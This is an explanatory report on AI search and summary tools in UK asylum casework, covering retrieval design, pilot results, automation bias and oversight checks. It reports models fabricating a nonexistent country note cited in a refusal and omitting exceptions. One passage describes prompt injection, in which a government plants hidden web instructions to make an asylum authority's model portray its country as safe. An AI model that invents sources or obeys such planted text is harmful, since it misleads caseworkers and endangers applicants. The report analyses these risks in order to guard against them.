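| Traceability | Gives a footnote for every piece of evidence | The original report, if the answer links only to the CPIN |

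The guide illustrates the importance of context with an example in which police arrest five people at a protest. If 500,000 people attended, police arrested 0.001% of the crowd, but if ten people attended, they arrested half. A summary that includes the arrests but omits the size of the crowd gives the caseworker almost no idea of the risk.

The team must also watch for false corroboration, where several sources repeat a claim that comes from a single source. Models make this worse. A caseworker who doubts an answer from APS, the Home Office's search tool, might put the same question to a public chatbot and get the same answer. But CPINs are on the government's website, so the chatbot may have learned the answer from the same note APS used.

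A CPIN is already a selection and summary of other reports, some of which summarise still earlier ones. When APS condenses it again, the caseworker moves another step away from the original evidence. A model summarising a CPIN works without the evidence that the specialists who wrote it saw but left out. The guide says that the team may also use AI to develop the CPIN itself, with a human editor always reviewing the result.

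The objection is weaker if the caseworker would otherwise skim a long note or search it for a keyword, because people miss exceptions that way too. A search tool could even help, if it finds a relevant passage that is worded differently from the caseworker's search.

### How a search tool produces an answer

Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that APS searches CPINs through a chat interface. The pilot version also searched the Home Office's Country of Origin Information Requests (COIRs). Such tools usually use retrieval-augmented generation, which Hallmann, Borchers and colleagues describe in *Enhancing Country of Origin Information Research with AI* as combining a language model with a search of external information. The Home Office doesn't name the design of APS in its published evaluation, but its description of the tool fits retrieval-augmented generation.

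A basic version works like this:

1. Software splits every document into short passages, or "chunks", and converts each into a list of numbers that represents roughly what it is about.
2. The caseworker types a question, and the software converts it in the same way.
3. The software compares the question with every passage and picks the closest few, perhaps five.
4. It puts those passages and the question into a prompt, and the model writes an answer.
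5. The caseworker sees the answer with links to the documents.

A common measure of closeness in the third step is the cosine of the angle between the question's list of numbers, $q$, and the passage's list, $c$:

$$\text{similarity}(q,c) = \frac{q \cdot c}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert c \rVert}.$$

The score is near 1 when the question and the passage concern much the same thing. It does not measure whether the passage is true, up to date or important to the claim.

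Johari (2026) distinguishes between finding existing text and rebuilding it. A tool like APS does both, so an answer can be wrong because the software found the wrong passage or because the model misstated the right one. Retrieval should still make fabrication less likely than with a chatbot that relies on its training alone, because it gives the model the relevant text.

### Where the answer can go wrong

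The search may return a passage that is on the right topic but doesn't answer the question. A question about police protection for women who leave violent husbands may bring up a passage about women attacked by strangers, since both mention women, violence and the police. Splitting the documents into chunks also causes mistakes. If a new chunk starts with "This does not apply to them in the north", the software may not be able to identify "them", and a search for that group could miss the sentence.

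The note may also be out of date. The Home Office updates CPINs about every two years, and normally uses evidence from the two years before drafting. By the time a note is replaced, some of its evidence can therefore be about four years old, or older if the team kept it for background. Even a new note can quickly become outdated. A note on Syria finished in November 2024 would have described a government that fell the next month. The Home Office keeps archived CPINs on its intranet, so a search tool has to exclude old versions or label them clearly.

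The model can omit qualifications when it writes the answer. Hallmann and colleagues describe an effect called "lost in the middle", in which a model gives less attention to the middle of its prompt than to the beginning and end. If the third of five passages contains an exception, the model may leave it out even though the search retrieved it.

A model's summary can also omit a legal qualification. The Upper Tribunal issues "country guidance" decisions on the risks in particular countries, which caseworkers and judges must normally follow. The Home Office sometimes departs from one in a Country Policy and Information Note (CPIN) because it thinks conditions have changed, and must then explain why. If the summary gives the new conclusion without mentioning the departure, the caseworker may not realise that a tribunal decision supports the applicant's claim.

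Answers about things a CPIN doesn't mention need particular care. The Home Office warns in its guide that an event may have happened, or an organisation may exist, even if a note omits it. Suppose a caseworker asks about arrests in a small town that the CPIN doesn't mention, and the tool's answer is "There is no evidence of arrests there." The accurate answer would be that the CPIN contains no information about the town. The first answer could easily appear in a refusal as a reason to disbelieve the applicant.

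A caseworker's doubts can affect the model's answer through the wording of the question. A model asked "What evidence is there that the police protect women?" will tend to list laws, hotlines and successful prosecutions, while one asked "How often do the police fail to protect women?" will tend to list police failures, perhaps from the same CPIN. Psychologists use the term confirmation bias for the tendency to prefer information that fits what one already thinks. A caseworker who reads the whole section will see both kinds of evidence, but one who asks only the first question may not. Asking both questions would be a simple precaution.

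The model can also invent a source when it writes the reference itself, giving a plausible title and date for a document that does not exist. The document must exist if the software instead attaches a link to a passage it retrieved, although it may not support the sentence next to the link.

### An exception that disappears

Consider an invented country with a religious minority of one million people. The authorities leave most of them alone but imprison people who host prayer meetings at home. About 2,000 people do this. In a typical year the authorities persecute 300 members of the minority, of whom 200 are hosts. The yearly risks are

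$$\frac{300}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.03\% \quad \text{for the minority as a whole}, \qquad \frac{200}{2{,}000} = 10\% \quad \text{for hosts}.$$

The country team can correctly write that members of the minority are, in general, unlikely to face a real risk of persecution and, several pages later, that people who host worship at home may face one.

A woman who hosted meetings for six years claims asylum in the UK. Her caseworker types, "Are members of this minority at risk?" The software picks five passages that name the minority, covering the general conclusion, the law, places of worship, schools and jobs. The passage about people who "host worship at home" doesn't name the minority, so it ranks sixth and is left out. The model answers that members of the minority are not generally at risk, and correctly links to the CPIN paragraph containing that conclusion.

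The caseworker opens the link and finds exactly that conclusion. The answer contains no false statements and the source is genuine, but the caseworker could believe everything the woman says and still refuse her.

Summaries of country information have to keep exceptions that would be too small to mention in a general description of the country, because people in danger are more likely to flee. This exception covers only 0.2% of the minority. But if one host in ten seeks asylum abroad, and one in 5,000 of the rest of the minority, there will be 200 hosts and about 200 others, so the exception will apply to about half of the applicants.

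APS would probably have found the passage if the caseworker's question had mentioned the prayer meetings. But the caseworker could mention them only after learning from the interview record that the woman hosted them, and a summary by ACS could have left that out. The Home Office says caseworkers using APS need to access the full CPIN or COIR. That would prevent the mistake if they read beyond the linked paragraph.

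### The APS pilot

The Home Office tested APS from October to December 2024 in two available units that had not taken part in the ACS pilot. Fifty caseworkers used the tool and logged 270 cases, while a comparison group of 30 logged 214. The Home Office found that APS users spent 37 minutes less per case on country research, about 12 before the interview and 25 when writing the decision. Both groups' cases had a similar mix of nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum, so easier cases probably don't explain the difference.

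This saving is larger than the 23 minutes for ACS, but it too relies on what caseworkers reported. It's also unclear whether the time saved led to more decisions, because the APS users logged 5.4 cases per person while the comparison group logged 7.1. People may have worked different hours or forgotten to log some cases, so these figures don't rule out a saving, but they don't show higher output either.

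Users reported that APS gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries. A caseworker who knows an answer is incomplete can open the CPIN, so the other 18% may be less worrying than they look. An answer that seems complete but leaves out an exception is more dangerous, and the user would probably count it among the 82%.

In the survey after the pilot, 79% of respondents were confident that APS accurately represented the CPIN, and 5% were not. Of the 39 people who responded, probably 31 were confident, two were not, and six chose neither answer. Like the 23% for ACS, the 5% measures respondents' confidence, not the tool's accuracy.

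The true error rate could be much higher than the rate users report. If a share $e$ of answers contain an error and users notice a share $d$ of those errors, they will report problems in a share $r = e \cdot d$ of answers. With $r = 5\%$, the true error rate is 25% if users notice only one error in five. The pilot provides no estimate of $d$. The evaluation describes no specialist check of APS answers against the CPINs, although specialists checked every summary in the ACS pilot. Such a check should be easier for APS than for most asylum tools, because the correct answer is in a document that the Home Office wrote.

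Reviewers also checked a dip sample of decisions, and a similar proportion passed in both groups. As with ACS, the pilot was too small to rule out a sizeable effect. On the same assumptions, the margin of error would have been about nine percentage points even if reviewers had checked all 484 logged cases.

In the survey, 54% of respondents said they would go on using APS, compared with 65% for ACS, even though APS appeared to save more time. Some saw no advantage over searching the CPINs directly. Three quarters thought the Home Office could improve the tool, for example by adding more sources. The Home Office replied that it had limited the tool on purpose to protect caseworkers' autonomy and avoid over-reliance.

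More recent evidence is thin. Norris told Parliament that specialists were testing APS as part of an ongoing evaluation. Open Rights Group reports that there is no quality check on the text APS generates. Both statements can be correct, since specialists can test a tool with sample questions while nobody checks its answers in real cases. The evaluation material might contain more evidence, but the ICO let the Home Office withhold it on the grounds that it concerned the formulation of government policy and included information supplied in confidence.

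The Home Office says it needs a larger sample and fuller costs to judge whether APS is good value for money. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) argues that the real challenge is to decide claims both quickly and accurately, without expensive court cases. By that measure, the 37 minutes saved are a gain only if the tool doesn't cause mistakes that a tribunal later has to correct, and the pilot didn't follow cases as far as the tribunal.

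### What specialists recommend

In *Unlocking Artificial Intelligence's Potential in COI Research*, a paper in a UNHCR research series, Kanoulas (2025) suggests that AI could help researchers collect and sort information, extract facts, cross-check claims and notice patterns in more material than a team could read. The paper mainly concerns specialists who write country reports, but Kanoulas says the benefits and risks also apply to caseworkers who research individual claims.

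Kanoulas compares this work with "technology-assisted review" in American lawsuits, where software helps lawyers find relevant documents in large collections. A US court accepted the practice in Da Silva Moore v Publicis Groupe (2012). Medical researchers use similar tools to screen studies. These are good precedents for using software to find documents but weaker ones for relying on a generated answer, because a lawyer who receives a ranked list still reads the documents.

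Kanoulas also recommends choosing tools carefully. Some need training or adaptation for country research, and some are unsuitable for sensitive tasks because of privacy risks or bias. A caseworker who pastes an applicant's story into a public chatbot to get a more specific answer could disclose that the person has claimed asylum. APS gives caseworkers an official alternative to public chatbots.

In their report for ACCORD, the Austrian Red Cross's country information unit, Hallmann and colleagues present retrieval as a way to base a model's answers on an outside collection of documents. Their recommendations cover data quality, bias, privacy, security and organisational rules. The quality of the collection matters because even a tool with perfect search will give an outdated answer if the document it finds is out of date.

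One of the security risks they discuss is prompt injection, in which someone uses text to change how a model behaves. A government that wanted its country to look safer could hide instructions on a web page for a foreign asylum authority's model to read. A tool that searches only Home Office documents is much less exposed to this than one that searches the web. This is a good reason to limit APS to those documents, although many users wanted more sources. With that limit, however, the tool can't find evidence the country team overlooked, and it has little to offer on countries without a CPIN.

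Hallmann and colleagues also warn about "agentic" systems, which carry out tasks and choose their own steps. An agent could search for sources, compare them and draft a report. It might catch more exceptions than a single search, but a caseworker would find it harder to reconstruct how it chose what to read. ACCORD's project aims to set standards for AI in country research and to build tools that meet them. The Home Office says its country team already refers to an ACCORD paper on the ethics of such work when using AI to develop CPINs.

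### The Moroccan refusal

In July 2026, an Upper Tribunal judge found that the Home Office had refused a Moroccan woman asylum on the basis of a Country Policy and Information Note (CPIN) that seems never to have existed. Said A.'s Dutch-language news report, *Londen weigert asiel Marokkaanse vrouw op basis van spookrapport*, gives her account. She fled Morocco after being forced to marry as a minor, and says she suffered rape and serious violence. She fears that her husband, whom she describes as powerful and convicted of a crime, will kill her. The refusal also affected her child.

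According to The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use after fake evidence cited*, the refusal letter relied on a CPIN dated July 2021, which it said showed that Morocco offered sufficient protection to women in her circumstances, so she could safely return. The judge found no sign of the CPIN in public records, and the Home Office's country policy team could not confirm that it existed. The judge concluded that "it appears that no such CPIN has ever existed."

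The judge also suggested that the letter had features consistent with AI-generated text. This inference is weaker than the finding about the CPIN. The team that writes CPINs is in a very good position to know whether one existed, but a missing source does not prove that a model wrote the text, because people can also misremember a title or copy a bad reference. It is still a good reason to ask whether a model was used. *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that Canada's Federal Court found that an adjudicator had relied on a "phantom" citation to remove the refugee status of a man who had lived in Canada since 2016.

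The Moroccan reference may not have come from APS. The case went through earlier stages before reaching the Upper Tribunal, so the refusal may well date from before July 2025, when all caseworkers got the tool. Tuckett found that some caseworkers had used ChatGPT and Copilot inappropriately in decision letters, and a general chatbot asked to write a refusal could plausibly invent a CPIN. A tool that attaches links to notes it has retrieved should be less likely to do so. The Home Office could help settle this by publishing the letter's date and the software the caseworker used.

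Whether a person or a model produced the reference, no visible evidence supported the caseworker's finding on state protection. Even a genuine CPIN might not have been enough to support it. If the police generally protect women from violent husbands, the caseworker still has to ask whether they would protect this woman from a husband as powerful as hers is alleged to be.

The false reference apparently went unnoticed until the appeal reached the Upper Tribunal, although CPINs are public and a caseworker, manager or lawyer could have looked for the cited note in a few minutes. A missing exception takes longer to catch. The CPIN exists and the link works, so someone has to read enough of the note to find what the answer left out.

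## Why caseworkers rely on model output

An exception missing from an APS answer, or a fact missing from an ACS summary, does no harm if the caseworker finds it in the original document. The Home Office relies on caseworkers to do that, and research on automation bias suggests when people catch a machine's mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of this bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, so no single rate applies to every official.

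### Three effects of a faulty summary

In an invented example, a man tells his interviewer that he fled two days after his cousin, a police clerk, warned him that his name was on an arrest list. He also mentions that his shop had been losing money.

A summary might falsely state that the cousin put the applicant's name on the list. A caseworker who accepts this may ask in the refusal letter why the applicant believed a cousin who had betrayed him. Another summary might leave out the warning, and a caseworker who misses the omission will wonder why the applicant fled when he did. A summary could also contain only true statements but open with the failing shop. The caseworker may then read the whole transcript as the story of a man who left to find work, and treat the warning as an afterthought.

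A caseworker who reads the transcript carefully should see that the summary's statement about the cousin is false and should find the warning it left out. Careful reading may do little to correct the summary's emphasis on the shop, because the transcript confirms that the shop was failing. Requiring caseworkers to read everything is therefore least effective when a summary frames the claim misleadingly.

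### Experiments in the cockpit

The idea of automation bias comes from research on aircraft cockpits in the 1990s. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared how people performed a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, each of 80 students had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and recommended the wrong response to six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

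Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Although the correct information was on the same screen, students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong recommendations, and only one student followed none of them.

The students relied on the aid even though they underrated it. On average, they thought it was about 82% reliable, when the real figure was 94%. They may have relied on it because checking the gauges took effort. A caseworker could likewise be sceptical of AI summaries and still not check whether one has left something out.

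The aid did improve the students' overall scores, from about 84% correct to 89%. When it was right, it raised the chance of a correct response by 13 percentage points. When it failed to announce an event, it lowered the chance that the student would respond at all by 38 points, so it had to be right about three times to make up for each event it missed. An asylum authority that measures only average quality could see a similar improvement while some applicants lose their claims because of the tool.

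Trained pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight in which almost all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of fire they could check.

Training also affects accepting wrong statements and missing omissions differently. In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick taught people about automation bias. The training made them less likely to follow wrong recommendations, but no less likely to miss events that the computer hadn't announced. Working in pairs reduced neither kind of error. If the same is true of caseworkers, a warning that summaries may contain mistakes will lead them to check the sentences in front of them, but will do little to help them notice what was left out.

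People who follow a wrong recommendation may not have checked other information, or may have checked it and trusted the machine more. Some look at the contradictory information and don't take it in. A caseworker who reads a transcript this way has followed the rule to read all the evidence but still missed the fact that contradicts the model's output.

These percentages don't carry over to asylum, where caseworkers have an hour or more with a transcript and don't have to follow a moving target. The difference between events the machine flagged and events it didn't probably does carry over. Many of the students stopped watching for themselves once they had an aid.

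### Following advice that fits

People may also accept a machine's advice when it fits what they already believe and doubt it when it doesn't, a pattern researchers call selective adherence.

Experiments in the Netherlands tested both tendencies with predictions about teachers' performance. In the first, participants saw a prediction, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence. They followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so the experiment found no automation bias in that sense. A second experiment repeated this result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and the source of the prediction again made no significant difference.

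When the researchers repeated the test with Dutch civil servants, they found no selective adherence. They ran it soon after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert. That is plausible, but officials may also behave differently from the general public.

The lack of a difference between algorithm and expert suggests that a faulty summary written by a colleague might mislead a caseworker as much as one from ACS. It doesn't show that people ignored the algorithm. ACS can also produce a summary for every interview, whereas a colleague would write only a few.

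*‘Just like I thought’* tested Dutch police officers with a realistic mock system for predicting crime. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgment, and explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. If caseworkers behave the same way, an experienced caseworker with sound judgment may reject a bad summary, but one who already thinks that people from a certain country usually lie may trust a summary because it fits that belief.

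Selective checking can turn random errors into biased ones. Suppose 20 summaries each contain an error, and ten of the errors make the applicant's account look stronger while ten make it look weaker. A sceptical caseworker checks the strong accounts more closely and catches eight of the ten errors that help applicants, but only four of the ten that harm them. That leaves two errors that help applicants and six that harm them. A sympathetic caseworker would produce the opposite imbalance. An evaluation of the summaries alone would miss this bias because the errors were balanced before the caseworker checked them.

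### Experiments with caseworkers, lawyers and judges

In the summer of 2025, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for benefits (*LLMs in social services*, 2026). Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance without looking anything up. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers set the suggestions in advance so that between 53% and 100% were correct, depending on the participant.

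| Share of suggestions that were correct | Caseworkers' average score |
| --- | --- |
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53% to 73% | 57% |
| 80% to 93% | 73% |
| 96% to 100% | 76% |

Even the poor chatbots helped on average. But on the questions that unaided caseworkers found easiest, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds, enough to reduce 75% accuracy to 25%. Many caseworkers evidently gave up answers they would otherwise have got right, so expertise does not reliably protect against wrong statements.

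The caseworkers also ignored a lot of good advice. On the hardest questions, those who received only correct suggestions scored 65%, compared with 22% for the control group. They would have scored 100% if they had followed every suggestion. Together, the two results suggest that people could not reliably tell the right suggestions from the wrong ones. However, they had no rulebook to check the suggestions against, whereas an asylum caseworker can check model output against the transcript.

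*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) also found that excessive distrust was more common than excessive trust. Members of the American public and cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point both failed to follow correct algorithmic advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The 1,592 members of the public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials, and the cadets did so in 3.9%. The cadets' lower rate may reflect their training, but they differ from the public in many other ways.

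These results count against the claim that officials will always follow a machine's recommendations. They are less reassuring about summaries, because a caseworker can reject a suggested answer, but she can't tell from a summary alone what it omits. Distrust helps if it makes her read the whole transcript carefully, but if it only makes her doubt the sentences in the summary, she still won't learn what was left out.

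In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) tested a use of AI closer to how caseworkers use ACS. In 2022, they gave 206 American law students three legal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. Each student also got a one-sentence AI summary of each complaint, AI highlighting of important words, both or neither. The students answered detailed questions about the text and judged whether the plaintiff should win.

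The summaries did not change how long the students took or the quality of their work. One measure of quality was the students' judgment about who should win, so this is some evidence against framing. But the researchers used only complaints whose summaries two lawyers had both rated ready for publication, and 58 of 100 met that standard. Because the students saw only good one-sentence summaries, the experiment cannot show whether people would notice a bad one.

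The best evidence in favour of such tools comes from Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first got JudgeGPT, a language-model assistant, and training in how to use it. The second got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the course. In districts with a median share of judges who had the tool and the specific training, courts resolved 6.3% more cases. Appeals fell slightly, and measures of writing quality rose slightly.

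This large experiment in real courts makes a general prediction of worse decisions harder to defend. It is less informative about missed evidence, because judges used the tool mainly to clarify the law and improve their drafts, not to learn what a witness had said. The researchers also measured quality by appeals and the text of judgments, which would not necessarily reveal a fact the judge had overlooked. The specific training steered judges towards limited tasks such as improving text and summarising, and away from open legal questions whose answers are hard to verify. A judge who has just heard the evidence can easily verify a summary, but a caseworker who has never met the applicant has to read the full transcript to do so.

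None of these experiments tested asylum caseworkers. The Home Office pilots involved them, but compared times, opinions and outcomes without giving anyone a summary known to be wrong. It is therefore unknown how often asylum caseworkers catch a material error in a model's summary.

### Work under targets

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites earlier studies which found that complex tasks and time pressure may make people rely more on decision aids. Asylum casework in the UK involves a lot of both. Tuckett reports that 252 caseworkers answered the questions below in a July 2025 survey by the inspectorate.

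| What caseworkers reported | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Targets are not at the right level | 86% |
| Senior managers prioritise quantity of output | 83.7% |
| Two hours is not enough for a thorough interview | 77% |
| They want to leave the job now or within a year | 70% |
| Their training did not equip them to write refusals effectively | 60% |
| They have had no mentoring | 44% |

Unhappy staff may have been more likely to answer, and senior managers told the inspectors that they valued quality and quantity equally. But the targets support the caseworkers' view. Managers raised productivity targets in July 2025 without a matching change on quality, when none of the main units was meeting its target of 75% satisfactory decisions. In the year to October 2025, 54% of decisions were satisfactory by the inspectors' count and 62% by the Home Office's, a difference the inspectors could not reconcile.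 The National Audit Office also found that faster processing had sometimes reduced quality in the wider system, according to EIN's *NAO analysis of asylum system finds short-term fixes have shunted problems elsewhere*.

Many caseworkers are also new. Between April 2024 and May 2025, 882 left, an annual rate of 42.2%, typically after about 11 months. The Home Office replied that attrition had been higher in 2021. In 2023, it hired more than 800 caseworkers without testing whether they could analyse evidence or write decisions. New staff probably gain the most from a summary, since they take longest to understand a claim. They are also less likely to know that a passing remark about a cousin's job could decide the claim.

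All this evidence dates from before ACS went live, and almost none of the surveyed caseworkers had used it. It describes the conditions into which the Home Office introduced the tool, not how people use it. But a caseworker with a target to meet has an obvious reason to trust a summary that is usually right. Reading the transcript closely takes time, and her managers will notice if she falls behind, whereas the applicant bears the consequences if she misses something.

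A caseworker may never find out that she made a mistake. After the Home Office moved to a new case management system, it could not give its units data on how appeals against their decisions ended, though it expected to fix this by the end of 2025. Even with that data, a caseworker who leaves after 11 months may be gone before a tribunal hears the appeal. Seeing a machine fail changes people's behaviour more than a run of successes does, so caseworkers who don't hear about the failures will have mostly good experiences of the tool and little reason to become more careful.

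A greater sense of responsibility might help, but it is hard to create. In flight simulations by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. The researchers also tried to create that feeling by making pilots account for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Telling caseworkers that the decision is theirs may not be enough to make them check the summary.

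### What users say about their own judgment

None of the 11 users interviewed in the ACS pilot felt that a summary had influenced a decision. According to the Home Office evaluation, they also saw no potential for this, because the tool does not replace any stage of the process. But users said the summaries oriented them to the basis of the claim, which is a form of influence. If a summary gets that basis wrong, the caseworker starts reading the transcript with the wrong idea of the claim.

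Eleven people are also too few to rule out a common problem. Even if each of them knew their own mind perfectly, and the Home Office had picked them at random from all users, the share of influenced users $p$ that would still give no positive answers 5% of the time is

$$(1-p)^{11} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.24.$$

Almost a quarter of users could therefore have felt influenced without any of them being interviewed. Caseworkers also had a reason to say they weren't influenced, because saying they were might sound like admitting they hadn't done their job properly.

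The larger difficulty is that people often don't know what influenced them. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning then stated in a questionnaire that such a warning was not enough on its own, and that it would be safer to leave the engine running if there were no other signs of fire, which contradicted what they had just done. Mosier and colleagues found that some pilots, when describing how they had reached their decisions, were likely to "remember" signs that they expected to see but that had not been there. This would make self-reports even less useful, because a caseworker could remember reading a statement in the transcript when it had appeared only in the summary.

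Users can also be wrong about how useful a tool is. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) built a tool for officials in Colorado who decide unemployment benefit claims. It suggested topics to follow up and drafted questions for the claimant and the employer. In a randomised trial on real past cases, officials rated the tool highly, and their work was much better than the historical records. But they did no better and worked no faster than colleagues in the trial who had no AI. Without that control group, the ratings and the comparison with past records would have suggested that the tool had improved their work. It may still have made officials more consistent with each other, which would be useful.

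The interviews can't show whether ACS influenced the pilot's decisions. An experiment could measure that influence without relying on caseworkers to notice it. Two groups of caseworkers would receive the same transcript and a summary, with a material fact missing from one group's summary, and researchers would compare their decisions.

### Do the saved minutes come from reading less?

The pilot's time savings are the main reason to doubt that caseworkers always read closely all the evidence that Norris says they must read. Those with ACS spent roughly 49 minutes on a transcript, and those without it roughly 72. If the summary itself took two minutes to read, 47 minutes were left for the transcript. To do everything the other group did in that time, they would have had to work about half as fast again:

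$$\frac{72}{47} \approx 1.5.$$

A person can speed up that much by skimming, but reviewing a transcript involves more than reading it once. A caseworker without a summary might read for 45 minutes and spend another 27 rereading to work out which answers matter. If the summary replaced that second pass, the caseworker could save most of those 27 minutes and still read every page once. Much of the time saved would then be time otherwise spent searching, and Norris's reply would be consistent with the pilot.

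AI highlighting cut the law students' total time by 30%, from about 22 minutes to 16, with no measured loss of quality. The time saving was almost the same as in the ACS pilot, but the highlighting pointed students to passages in the original document, which the pilot version of ACS did not do.

The students who got only a summary saved no significant time. They had to answer detailed questions about the complaint, so they couldn't rely on the summary alone. The comparison is loose because a one-sentence summary is much shorter than anything ACS would produce, but the result fits the idea that a summary saves a lot of time mainly when people read less of the original. Skimming therefore probably accounts for at least some of the 23 minutes. The pilot can't show how much, because the Home Office had only the caseworkers' own logs, whereas Nielsen and colleagues recorded every second which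 part of the document was on the screen.

The duty to read everything also limits how much time the tool can save. If caseworkers read the transcript as closely as before, the summary saves only the time they used to spend finding the relevant passages. The more time the Home Office counts as saved, the less plausible it is that caseworkers still read as closely.

### How much close reading matters

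Suppose ACS produces 100 summaries and 22 of them are faulty, which is the share that failed the first live check. Suppose also that half of the faulty ones are wrong about a material fact, meaning one that could affect the decision. That makes 11 summaries with a material error. If caseworkers catch a share $c$ of these errors, the number that reach the decision is

$$100 \times 0.22 \times 0.5 \times (1-c) = 11(1-c).$$

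If full reading catches 90% of the errors, about one reaches the decision, compared with about seven if skimming catches 40%. Apart from the 22, these values are assumptions, and no study has measured them for asylum caseworkers. An error that reaches the decision won't always change the outcome, because the claim may succeed or fail for other reasons.

In practice some caseworkers would read closely and others would skim. If a quarter of the cases went to people who skim, the total would be

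$$0.75 \times 1.1 + 0.25 \times 6.6 \approx 2.5,$$

and about two-thirds of those errors would come from the quarter who skim. An average for the whole department would hide this, and an applicant has no say in which kind of caseworker gets the file.

Caseworkers also miss facts when they work without a summary, so the tool does not cause every missed fact. Suppose they would overlook a material fact in four of 100 cases when working from the transcript alone, and that an accurate summary would prevent all of those mistakes. With ACS, the number would fall to about one if they still read the transcript in full, but rise to about seven if they skimmed it. On these assumptions, a tool with the same failure rate makes decisions better or worse depending on how closely caseworkers read after seeing the summary.

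## Checks on model-assisted decisions

The Home Office mainly relies on caseworkers to guard against faulty summaries, by requiring them to read all the evidence and make the decision themselves. This makes the caseworker responsible for the outcome, but it doesn't ensure that anyone finds the errors. Somebody has to compare the model's text with its source, or the decision with the evidence, and be able to act on what they find.

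### Why "a human decides" is not a check

A caseworker can decide a claim without comparing the summary with the transcript, and software can't easily force the comparison. The Home Office designed APS so that caseworkers need to open the full CPIN. But *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion commissioned by the campaign group Open Rights Group, points out that requiring caseworkers to open a document doesn't require them to consider all of it.

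Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, made a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee these algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies ask, such as spot an algorithm's mistakes. Second, promising human oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty tool, and lets the agency and its supplier blame the official when something goes wrong.

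Green wants the agency to justify using the tool at all, and to produce evidence that the people overseeing it can do the job. He wants the public to be able to review that case, and reject it, before the tool goes live.

The best argument for human oversight is that much of the evidence against it comes from tools that give a score or a recommendation. A judge can't look up whether a prediction that a defendant will reoffend is true, but a caseworker can compare a summary with the transcript and find every error, including omissions. Officials also make mistakes without software, and a tool whose users miss some of its errors may still leave applicants better off than before.

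This reply shows that oversight of summaries could work, which is more than Green's evidence would suggest for risk scores. It doesn't show that oversight does work, but the evidence Green demands would be easy to collect here. The Home Office could plant one known omission in the summary of an old case, give it to 100 caseworkers and count how many notice. If 60 did, the true detection rate would probably lie between 50% and 69%. The Home Office relies on this safeguard, but nobody has published such a test for ACS.

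### Nine checks compared

| Check | Can it catch omissions? | Main cost | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Links from each summary sentence to the transcript | Not directly | More complex software | Pilot users missed them |
| Reading the transcript before the summary | Yes, if the caseworker reads closely | Most of the time saved | Experiments on similar designs outside asylum |
| Specialist check before use | Yes | Up to three times the time saved | The 2024 ACS pilot |
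| Dip sample afterwards | Yes, but only in the sampled files | Low | 203 live summaries |
| Second caseworker who hasn't seen the summary | Yes | A second full reading | None for summaries |
| Correction by the applicant | Yes | Interpreting and some delay | None for summaries |
| Log of each use | No, but it shows which files to reopen | Storage, and monitoring of staff | None for summaries |
| Independent audit | Yes, if the auditors read transcripts | Moderate | Inspections of ordinary casework |
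| Limiting the tool to low-risk tasks | Partly | A less helpful tool | Experiments with highlighting |

### Links and reading order

Links from each summary sentence to the transcript, which the pilot version of ACS lacked, mainly help caseworkers catch false statements, but they could also help catch omissions. If an interview has 150 answers and the summary cites 40 of them, the software could shade the other 110 in the transcript to show the caseworker which answers the model hadn't used. Most would be unimportant, but a caseworker looking through them might well notice the one about officers visiting the applicant's mother. Shading would still miss an answer that the model cited but only partly reported.

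Caseworkers would catch more mistakes if they read the transcript and noted the facts that seem to matter before opening the summary. They would notice if the summary left out a fact on their list, and they might find facts in it that they had missed. The summary would also have less influence on how they see the claim, because they would already have formed a view.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested related designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), including one in which people made their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion. In a task about healthier meals, designs that made people think first reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but people liked the most effective designs least. Caseworkers with targets would have another reason to dislike deciding first, because reading the full transcript before the summary would use up most of the 23 minutes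 the summary saves. The summary would then serve mainly to improve decisions, although the Home Office bought it to speed them up.

### Checks by other people

Specialists can catch omissions before they do any harm, as they did in the pilot when they withdrew 9% of the summaries. The difficulty is cost. To find an omission, a specialist has to read the transcript, which took caseworkers without ACS roughly 72 minutes. If a specialist needs as long, the share of summaries the Home Office could check before using up all the time the tool saves is

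$$\frac{23}{72} \approx 32\%.$$

Checking every summary would take about three times as much time as the tool saves. If the Home Office checked one in ten, the checks would average about seven minutes per summary, leaving 16 of the 23 minutes saved. It could use those checks where an omission is most dangerous, for example on claims that the caseworker intends to refuse without having met the applicant.

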